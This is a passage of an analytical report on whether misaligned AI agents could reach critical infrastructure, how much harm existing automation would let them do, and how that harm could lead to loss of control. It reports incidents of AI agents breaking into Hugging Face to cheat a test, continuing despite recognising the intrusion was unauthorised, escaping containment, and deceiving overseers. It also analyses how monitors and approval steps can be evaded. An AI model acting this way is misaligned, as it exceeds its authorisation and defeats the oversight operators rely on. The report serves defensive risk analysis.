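Developers must design such a system so that people can oversee it while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, guard against automation bias, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it safely. The company using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

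The Act does not require a person to approve each action the system takes. Supervision with a veto could satisfy it, as long as the person can use the veto in time. Many current agents may also fall outside the duty. The Act exempts some systems that perform narrow or preparatory tasks, and this exemption might cover an agent that summarises outage requests for a reviewer. An agent that trades shares or pays invoices is not a safety component of an electricity or water supply.

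The oversight duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure. High-risk systems already in service by then will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly, so an electricity company that installs one in 2027 could run it for years without having to comply.

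## Could a misaligned AI agent get access to these systems?

A misaligned AI agent could probably get access to some of these systems, most easily where a company gives it an account for legitimate work. In 2026, AI models broke into the control network of a laboratory factory, and agents at two AI companies entered outside organisations' systems without authorisation. There appears to be no public case of a misaligned agent controlling a working power grid, factory or payment system.

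Whether an agent could get into these systems and whether it would misuse its access are separate questions. An agent that already schedules a utility's maintenance has access, so only the second question remains. A model that breaks into a test network at a researcher's request has shown that it can break in, but not that it would act against its user's wishes.

The chance of harm depends on both how likely an agent is to get access and how likely it is to misuse it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 utilities each give an agent access, and each agent has a 0.1% chance of seriously misusing it in a year. That makes one expected case a year. Suppose each utility also faces a 1% chance each year that an outside agent tries to break in, and 5% of those attempts succeed. That adds half an expected case a year. A trusted agent can therefore be the larger risk even if it is much less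 likely to misbehave.

### Three routes to access

| Route | Who lets the agent in | What has to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Granted for a job | The operator | The agent's conduct |
| Inherited through a supplier or shared platform | The supplier, sometimes without the operator's knowledge | The agent's conduct |
| Gained without permission | Nobody | The agent's conduct and somebody's defences |

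Infrastructure operators still give AI agents fairly narrow access. The agents that review outages for California's grid operator, for example, can change only their own reports and alerts. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) summarises a survey in which 87.7% of respondents were using, testing or planning to use AI for operational technology (OT) security, but only 7.9% had deployed it for several security functions. Nozomi sells AI products for OT security and co-sponsored the survey. If even half of those plans go ahead, many more agents will have accounts on industrial networks within a few years.

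Inherited access is harder for an operator to control. A water company might bar AI agents from its pump controls, but an agent could still reach them if the firm that maintains the control software uses one to diagnose faults. SANS notes that engineering firms and other suppliers often hold trusted access to many industrial sites, along with detailed documents about them, and that an intruder who compromises one supplier can gain leverage over dozens of operators. The warning concerns human intruders, but an agent working for the supplier would already have the same access.

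An agent that gains unauthorised access without anyone telling it to has already acted against its users' intentions. If someone did tell it to, the case is misuse. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a misuse case that the security company Dragos reported in May, in which an intruder used commercial AI, mostly Claude, against several Mexican government organisations. The AI identified a water-sector system as a possible way into operational technology (OT), but Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached the control equipment.

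### What the capability tests measured

Booz Allen, an American consulting firm, tested leading AI models on an isolated network in its Virginia laboratory. The network represented a factory, with hundreds of devices, real industrial controllers and a robotic arm. Researchers told the models the network's boundaries but gave them no engineering documents. The models met every objective in eight scenarios, and in the last one they moved the arm.

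In one run, a model got from the edge of the network to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) also reports this figure. A single run does not show how long a typical attempt takes. But if defenders had to respond in that time, many would be too slow. Knight Capital's staff, for example, needed about 45 minutes to stop a trading system they could see was malfunctioning.

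The test's rules required the models to pause for a person's approval before anything physical happened, and the models did so. This is encouraging evidence about models that follow their instructions, but if the pause depended on the models' cooperation, it would offer little protection against a misaligned one.

The security company Frenos tested planning alone. It gave ten models information about possible industrial targets and asked them to work out how to achieve specific objectives. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reports the results of 2,520 attempts to produce a complete plan:

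| Models | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Best three | About 90% |
| Three others that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Strongest foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Strongest US open-weight model | 5.2% |

Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot tell why some frontier models did so much worse than others. The 36.2% may matter more in the long run than the 90%, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, and its developer cannot withdraw it after discovering a problem. Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, said the researchers had used a fairly simple setup and that a better one could have improved the scores.

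Both firms sell security services, so they benefit when infrastructure companies worry about AI. Neither test measured success against a live operator, whose staff might notice something odd, phone a colleague and disconnect the equipment. A good plan can also fail at the first unexpected obstacle. But Sabin points out that industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected traffic, so even a failed attempt could disrupt a service.

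In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the British government's AI Security Institute tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on a simulated company network and a simulated industrial control system. Each tenfold increase in the computing power the models used added roughly the same amount of progress, and the institute saw no sign of this levelling off. A test that limits computing power may therefore underestimate what the same model could do with more.

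Newer models are considerably stronger. OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have beaten the hardest hacking test the institute had built, according to *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026). This result is about hacking in general and does not by itself show that the models could operate a plant's equipment.

Defences can improve as well. In September 2026, Booz Allen (2026) announced that a leading model could take full control of a network without human guidance, and launched a product to counter such attacks. In the company's own tests, its countermeasures reduced the success of autonomous attackers by more than 95%, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided*. Even if that figure held elsewhere, repeated attempts could still succeed. An agent with a 5% chance of success per attempt would have a 64% chance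 of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because defenders who notice one can block the next, so the risk depends heavily on detection.

### What agents did without being told

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring their hacking ability and had deliberately reduced their safeguards. OpenAI (2026) says the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test and searched Hugging Face's systems for the answers.

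OpenAI's fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), calls the models' actions misaligned with their assigned tasks. The models were trying to cheat, and nothing suggests that they wanted to harm Hugging Face. But the intrusion was not simply a mistake, because some agents noted in their written reasoning that it was probably unauthorised, and the group carried on. Some agents also stopped working on their own tasks to collect access and information that might help the others.

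One agent hesitated because it recognised that the test did not cover real outside systems. Another agent then set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. A company that requires an agent to get approval therefore also has to make sure that a person gives it.

OpenAI's containment failed too, even though its staff had weeks to intervene. In late May, an internal team saw an agent use the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was. They fixed the problems they knew about and allowed testing to resume, and by 8 July agents were back on the internet. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company connected the two events the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also emphasises the missed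 warnings. As in the Ohio control room in 2003, people had the authority to intervene but lacked accurate information about what was happening.

This is weaker evidence about ordinary work because the agents had instructions to break into software, and most of the trouble came from tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. But an infrastructure company could also set an impossible task by accident, such as fitting more repairs into a week than the grid can safely accommodate. It would be wise to give the agent an easy way to report that the job can't be done.

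Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). This shows poor containment. It would also show an unintended aim if the model recognised that the organisations were real and continued anyway, much as OpenAI's agents did. If it instead mistook them for part of its exercise, the attacks were an error.

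OpenAI caught alignment problems in GPT-6.1 Astra before releasing it. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had cancelled the model's planned October launch. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. An agent that strays from its authorised tasks would be a poor choice for any job with access to infrastructure, however narrow its written permissions.

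| Case | Unintended aims? | Poor containment? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Yes | Yes |
| An OpenAI pre-release model that left its test environment and posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, which Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions | Unclear | Yes |
| Anthropic's model and three organisations | Unclear | Yes |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes, in tests | No, OpenAI withheld it |

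The European Commission may open formal investigations of both companies as early as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Stanciuc cites. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office requested information in October after judging the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The AI Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers incidents during internal tests (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). If it does not, the Act's duties may begin only after the stage at which these agents escaped.

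### Obstacles to getting in

There are good reasons to doubt that success in a laboratory would carry over to a working plant. Two waterworks may use different controllers, programs and names for the same equipment, so an intruder who has learned one has to start again at the other. Many plants separate their control networks from their office networks. Often only a few local engineers know how a particular process behaves. Past attacks also needed long preparation. The intruders who cut off power in Ukraine in December 2015 had spent at least six months inside the power companies' networks. *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the expertise and effort required have often discouraged hackers from trying.

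The 2026 tests weaken the last of these obstacles most. Pogorelec writes that a single run in Booz Allen's laboratory combined work that used to take several specialists days. A skilled engineer could have done most of what the models did, so the gain was mainly in speed. In Ukraine, however, the attackers spent some of those months learning how real staff worked. The laboratory had no working control room, so the tests can't show how much of that learning an AI model could skip.

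Varied equipment also gave less protection than sceptics would expect, since the models coped with unfamiliar devices without any documents. A new laboratory is still easier to understand than a 40-year-old refinery with decades of unrecorded modifications. But equipment can vary little across hundreds of sites. IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026) reports that in October 2026, attackers changed settings on refrigeration controllers at more than 700 shops in France, causing fires and food losses worth tens of millions of euros. France attributed the attack to a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

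The evidence about site knowledge is more mixed. Frenos gave its models information about the targets, so its test cannot show whether the models could have found it themselves. TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* reports concern that AI can absorb technical drawings and process manuals from public sources. But a manual describes a pump as the manufacturer delivered it, which may not be how the plant uses it today. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports that, according to the security company Kaspersky, industrial firms are putting their OT problems to public AI models. Kaspersky expects attackers to benefit eventually, though that depends partly on whether the AI providers train on those conversations.

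Separated networks slowed Booz Allen's models and sometimes exposed their activity, but the models often found another route. Dragos believes separation and complexity no longer protect these systems, according to SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*. That goes too far for plants with no incoming connection, such as the wastewater works that send data out over a one-way link. Plants that rely on software to keep two connected networks apart are less well protected.

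All four obstacles matter much less when an operator or supplier gives the agent access. The agent then has an account on the part of the network it would need to reach, the site's documents and, quite possibly, an engineer who will answer its questions.

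## What would existing automation let such an agent do?

An agent with access could use existing automation to act without asking anyone, faster than people can respond, and sometimes at many sites at once. In most cases it would still have to stay within limits people had already set. It could do much more damage if it could change those limits or disable the separate protection behind them, but either action usually requires a person's approval.

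### What an agent gains when nobody has to approve

If an action needs no prior approval, an agent can take it without persuading or deceiving a human reviewer. How much this helps the agent depends on how good the reviewer would have been. Removing a reviewer who catches 60% of harmful proposals makes a harmful action 2.5 times as likely to go ahead, because 40% would have passed anyway. Removing an overloaded reviewer who catches only 20% makes it 1.25 times as likely. The difference is larger when a plan needs several approvals. If a plan requires five harmful actions and the reviewer judges each one independently, all five would pass about 1% of the time with the first reviewer and 33% of the time with the overloaded one.

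When a reviewer refuses a request, people also learn that something may be wrong, but an agent can try to avoid a refusal by lying. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes laboratory tests in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms, then made false statements about what they had done. Prior approval is therefore much weaker protection against a misaligned agent if the reviewer sees only what the agent reports.

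Speed helps the agent most when its commands take effect almost immediately. An instant payment is final within ten seconds, and Knight Capital's faulty program built up billions of dollars in unwanted positions in 45 minutes. Much physical equipment responds more slowly. A tank holding 20 cubic metres of water and supplying 50 litres a second takes almost seven minutes to empty after its inlet closes. An operator could act in that time if someone is watching and the level on the screen is correct. Speed also gives the agent little advantage over a protective relay, which can disconnect a line in less than a tenth of a second, because a language model usually needs seconds to choose its next step.

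An agent with standing approval would send the same kinds of command as ordinary software, so a monitor that looks for unusual commands might find nothing. Small harms are easier to hide this way than large ones. If staff examine a random 1% of the day's actions and always recognise a harmful one, they have about a 10% chance of finding at least one of ten harmful actions, but a 99% chance of finding at least one of 500. Large harms also tend to have visible effects, such as a change in a bank's balance or the pressure in a pipe. Harm is harder to detect when it comes from a combination of ordinary actions, like the two maintenance jobs that would together cut off a town.

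The agent's most dangerous gain would probably be the ability to act across many sites, because people usually set each site's limits for that site alone. A limit on a whole fleet of home batteries, for example, would stop the agent only if the platform could not change that limit.

Agents at different companies could also act alike without a common platform, because a few models now support services in many sectors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a fault in one model can affect every application that uses it, and that even separately developed models may share weaknesses. Thapa and colleagues similarly argue that one compromised component in an AI supply chain can expose otherwise unconnected organisations. Differences in equipment between sites, local protective systems and on-site staff would reduce the damage. Introducing each new model at a few sites first would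 also help, though a misaligned agent might behave well until it was running everywhere.

### Three levels of authority

An agent's authority determines how much harm these gains would allow. It may be able to act within operating limits, change the limits, or disable independent protection. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses an idea from safety engineering, that control means keeping a system within its safety constraints and people lose control when the system moves outside them. By this definition, an agent that acts within well-chosen limits cannot cause a loss of control, but an agent that changes the limits can. One that disables protection can too, and it also removes the equipment that would have brought the system back within its constraints or shut it down.

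Suppose a company has £5 million in its account and lets an agent pay up to £20,000 of invoices a day. The bank caps the company's payments at £100,000 a day, and staff check the account every morning.

| What the agent can do | What still limits it | Most it could pay out before the next check |
|---|---|---|
| Pay within the company's limit | The company's daily limit | £20,000 |
| Change the company's limit | The bank's daily cap | £100,000 |
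| Change the company's limit and remove the bank's cap | The money in the account | £5 million |

An agent that stays within its limits can usually do only limited harm, but how much depends on how often somebody checks. If staff looked at the account only once every 30 days, the agent could pay out £600,000 without breaking its original limit. Limits also protect less if people chose them badly or left out combinations of actions. Barrett and colleagues point out that a system can become dangerous even when every part of it works as intended.

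Approval is most valuable for changes to limits, and reviewing those changes also takes less time than reviewing every action. If a plant's valves move 10,000 times a day, spending five seconds on each movement would take almost 14 hours. A reviewer could spend an hour on each change to the plant's limits and need only ten hours a month if engineers make ten such changes in that time. Few of these changes are too urgent to wait for a proper review.

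An agent without permission to change a limit may still get a person to change it. In a hypothetical case from Thapa and colleagues, a grid operator who accepts an AI assistant's unsafe advice may alter protection settings. Other software then reuses the same wrong information, which delays recovery. The person who approves a new limit therefore needs to know why the old one was there, preferably from a source other than the agent.

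Disabling independent protection can turn a recoverable fault into permanent damage. The change may also go unnoticed, because a plant can run normally for months without needing its emergency shutdown. Requiring human approval helps, but a barrier that an agent cannot reach through a network, such as a mechanical relief valve, is better. In finance, a separate organisation often provides the barrier. For example, a trading firm's agent might change the firm's own limits, but the exchange sets the price bands.

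*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben et al., 2025) recommends giving an AI system only the permissions its task requires. It also warns that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more. A company could reduce this risk by having someone who does not work with the agent approve its permissions.

### How the remaining safeguards differ by sector

The table describes typical arrangements, and individual companies may have stronger or weaker ones.

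| Sector | Remaining approval | Intervention window | Independent limits | Reversibility | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power grids | Switching, ordered load shedding, restoration and some dispatch | None for protective relays, minutes for dispatch, days for planned work | Protective relays and automatic load shedding | Power often returns within a day, but damaged equipment can take months to replace | How privately owned equipment will behave together |
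| Factories and waterworks | Start-up, bypasses and changes to control programs | Seconds to hours, depending on the process | Safety shutdown systems, interlocks and relief valves | Staff can restart a stopped process, but cannot undo an explosion or poisoning | How well protection resists deliberate interference |
| Payments | Large business payments and some flagged payments | Seconds for instant payments, longer if a bank holds them | Bank and network limits, fraud and sanctions checks | Card payments often, other transfers usually only if the recipient agrees | What share of payments a person reviews |
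| Markets | Strategies, software releases and exceptions | Almost none for one order, minutes or hours for a large sale | Brokers' checks, price bands and trading halts | Exchanges cancel some mistaken trades, but most stand | How many firms' programs will react alike |
| Goods and warehouses | New suppliers, loading plans and flagged cargo | Hours to weeks | Customs checks, contracts and ship-stability checks | Mostly reversible, except for spoiled or missing essentials | How long staff can work without the software |
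| Trains and aircraft | Air traffic clearances and many train movements | Seconds to minutes | Automatic braking and collision-avoidance systems | Delays are recoverable, deaths are not | How failures in supporting networks spread |
| Driverless road vehicles | Permits and operating areas | Almost none for a manoeuvre, minutes for the fleet | Mainly the company's own back-up systems, plus regulators' orders | Staff can recover a stopped car, but cannot undo an injury | Whether the same error will recur across a fleet |

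People have little time to intervene in automated finance, but outside organisations set many of its limits, and most direct losses are financial. In industrial processes, people often have more time, but mistakes can kill. With driverless vehicles, people have little time to intervene and mistakes can kill, and few of the limits are independent of the company that runs the vehicles. Their safety record, which may be good, measures ordinary driving and not what a misaligned agent with authority over the fleet would do.

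### Outage, mass harm and loss of control

An outage stops a service until people restore it. Mass harm means very many deaths or enormous losses. Loss of control means that people cannot stop or redirect AI systems, or can do so only by accepting extreme losses. One can lead to another, but an agent's ability to cause a blackout is weak evidence that it could kill millions or rule anyone.

How many people an outage kills depends on how long it lasts and what else has failed. Millions of people lost electricity during the Texas winter storm of February 2021, which killed 246 by the state's count, many of them from cold. The same power cuts in mild weather would probably have killed far fewer. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that critical failures of advanced AI could disrupt many essential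 services and worsen weaknesses elsewhere. Hospitals, for example, can run on generators for a while, but they also need water and fuel deliveries.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as examples of catastrophic harm. Official investigators estimated that the 2003 blackout cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion, so 10 to 25 such blackouts would reach the financial threshold without coming close to a million deaths. The 272 experts in the study put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5% over five years if precautions did not improve. That figure is an average of their opinions, and it covers weapons, deception and other routes to catastrophe as well as infrastructure.

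Stix and colleagues place AI incidents on two scales: severity, and how hard it is to stop the harm from continuing. They distinguish three degrees:

- A deviation causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain.
- A bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty.
- A strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

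If an agent caused a national blackout and engineers then shut it out, the event would count as "bounded" at most in Stix and colleagues' scheme. Their scheme leaves out the lasting disempowerment of people who survive, because they consider it too uncertain. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) instead distinguishes cases where regaining control is extremely costly from cases where it is impossible. This distinction is useful for infrastructure because people may be able to switch an agent off but be unwilling to accept the consequences.

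In active loss of control, an AI system evades or resists human oversight. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions until those decisions become too complex or opaque to oversee. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) names competitive pressure and strong trust in AI among the causes. Passive loss of control can happen even if nobody intends it and the AI isn't misaligned.

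Engineers can still understand a fast relay's settings, test it and change them next week, so fast automation is not by itself passive loss of control. People would begin to lose control if nobody could still explain those settings, or if the company could not stop the system long enough to change them. Christiano, in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, observes that people who deploy AI today often have to understand it well, but expects AI to take over some of that work too. One AI system might then write the limits for another, and a person might approve both without understanding them.

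### How automation could contribute to a catastrophe

In *What failure looks like*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) gave an early account of how dependence on automation could end badly. He argues that training could produce AI systems that seek influence, because behaving well in training would be a good way to get it. These systems would make themselves useful at first, and people would rely on them more and more, until they could no longer recover from a "correlated automation failure", in which many systems fail together. The systems would then have less reason to cooperate. A war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack might start the failure, and each system that failed would create unfamiliar conditions for others.

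This argument relies on infrastructure automation at the point where people can no longer recover, but automation alone does not make a system seek influence. If every protective relay in a country failed tomorrow, the consequences could be terrible, but the relays would do nothing to prevent their replacement. Christiano distinguishes his scenario from an ordinary accident mainly because powerful influence-seeking systems would remain afterwards, and people probably could not get rid of them. For the argument to hold, essential services would therefore have to depend on AI systems with their own aims. Today's advisory agents and single-purpose controllers are mostly not such systems.

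Many systems can also fail together without any misalignment. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, a November 2025 essay, imagines a minor bug whose effects spread through AI agents at cloud companies, power utilities and trading platforms. Each agent does what its owner intended, but there is a severe outage, hundreds of people die and stocks lose trillions of dollars in value. People eventually regain control by temporarily closing all the markets and repairing the systems.

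Other researchers expect a slower process. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need human work, and partly because people vote and choose what to buy. For over a century, about 60% of US economic output has gone to workers as pay. If AI did most of that work, companies would need fewer employees and governments would depend less on taxing workers. Both would have less reason to respond to what people want, and each could use its influence to make the other even less responsive.

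Infrastructure automation contributes only modestly so far to this argument, at the step where institutions stop needing human labour. Power grids and payment networks have long run with few people per megawatt or transaction, while the rest of the economy has continued to employ people. Kulveit and colleagues themselves say that people have delegated only a small share of economic choices, with examples including trading and logistics. This description is fair for the whole economy, but not for share trading alone.

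Infrastructure matters more to a later possibility they describe, in which the economy stops maintaining services people need because serving AI is more profitable. The important approvals would then be about investment and who gets scarce electricity or water, because people could approve every switching order on a grid and still not be served by it.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) is mainly about people who might use AI to seize power. Coups have needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, or at least not to resist, and AI could replace many of them. Kulveit and colleagues similarly note that human security forces can refuse orders. The coup argument therefore depends mainly on automating armies and governments, and a coup could succeed without automated power stations.

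Infrastructure workers helped defeat a coup in Germany in March 1920. After right-wing forces seized Berlin, a general strike stopped trains and cut off electricity, many officials refused to cooperate, and the coup collapsed within days. Workers would have less of this power if the grid and railways could run without them. Most of today's automation would reduce a strike's effects only temporarily, because people still have to repair equipment, deliver fuel and deal with unusual conditions.

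### Why an attack might not lead to catastrophe

One reply to these arguments is that most damage is local and people can repair it. After the 2015 attack in Ukraine, customers had power again within six hours, and Spain restored almost all its demand within a day of the 2025 blackout. These recoveries are good evidence that people can repair the damage when a failure leaves most equipment intact and ends before repairs begin.

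The reply is weaker when damage covers many sites. If crews can restore 40 sites a day, they need 25 days to restore 1,000. If an agent that still has access disables another 50 each day, the crews fall further behind until they remove its access. Repairs also slow when crews depend on the service that failed, such as the phone network, or when they must replace a large transformer, which can take a year or more.

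A series of smaller failures could also lead to a catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how less severe disruptions might gradually weaken a society's resilience until one critical event causes a catastrophe. A company could repair each failure but use up its spare parts, money and staff in the process.

A second reply is that an AI agent needs the same electricity and networks as everyone else. Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that software, unlike a physical weapon, does not run out of fuel or ammunition. They are only partly right, because software still needs a working computer and a power supply, so an agent that blacked out the region where it was running might stop itself.

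But an agent could run in another country, or in a data centre with its own generators. It might also have a short-term aim that does not require it to survive, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to find answers to a test. Dubber and Lazar recommend analogue back-ups for infrastructure, which would limit the damage wherever the agent was running and whatever its aim.

An agent's dependence on infrastructure gives better protection if the agent has long-term aims, since it would need people to maintain power stations and make computer chips until machines could. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress while people lose influence. A long collapse of the grid would probably interrupt that progress, so an agent seeking influence would have a reason to keep the electricity on. This makes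 a deliberate blackout less likely, but it does not stop the agent from gaining authority over the grid.

The third reply is that disrupting infrastructure does not give an agent lasting control. An agent that cuts off electricity does not gain the power to make people obey it, and it gives them a strong reason to remove it. In a comment on *What failure looks like*, the researcher Carl Shulman argues that its scenarios imply AI control of military force that people cannot overcome. Existing infrastructure automation does not give an agent control of such force. The reply would be much weaker if armies and police forces also depended on AI systems that acted together.

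A disruption could lead to lasting control if people responded by giving AI more authority. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points to critical domains where a government might hand over power to deal with a crisis and so lose control of the domain. After a blackout, for example, a government might let an AI system set protection limits across the whole grid because engineers could not agree on them quickly enough. The change could be hard to reverse, even if it were lawful and popular.

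People may also keep an agent they distrust because they cannot run the service without it. The agent is easier to remove if staff can run the service manually, but few industrial companies are sure theirs could. If a company's main automation supplier had built the agent into its products, removing it safely might take as long as replacing the supplier, which for many companies would be a year or more.
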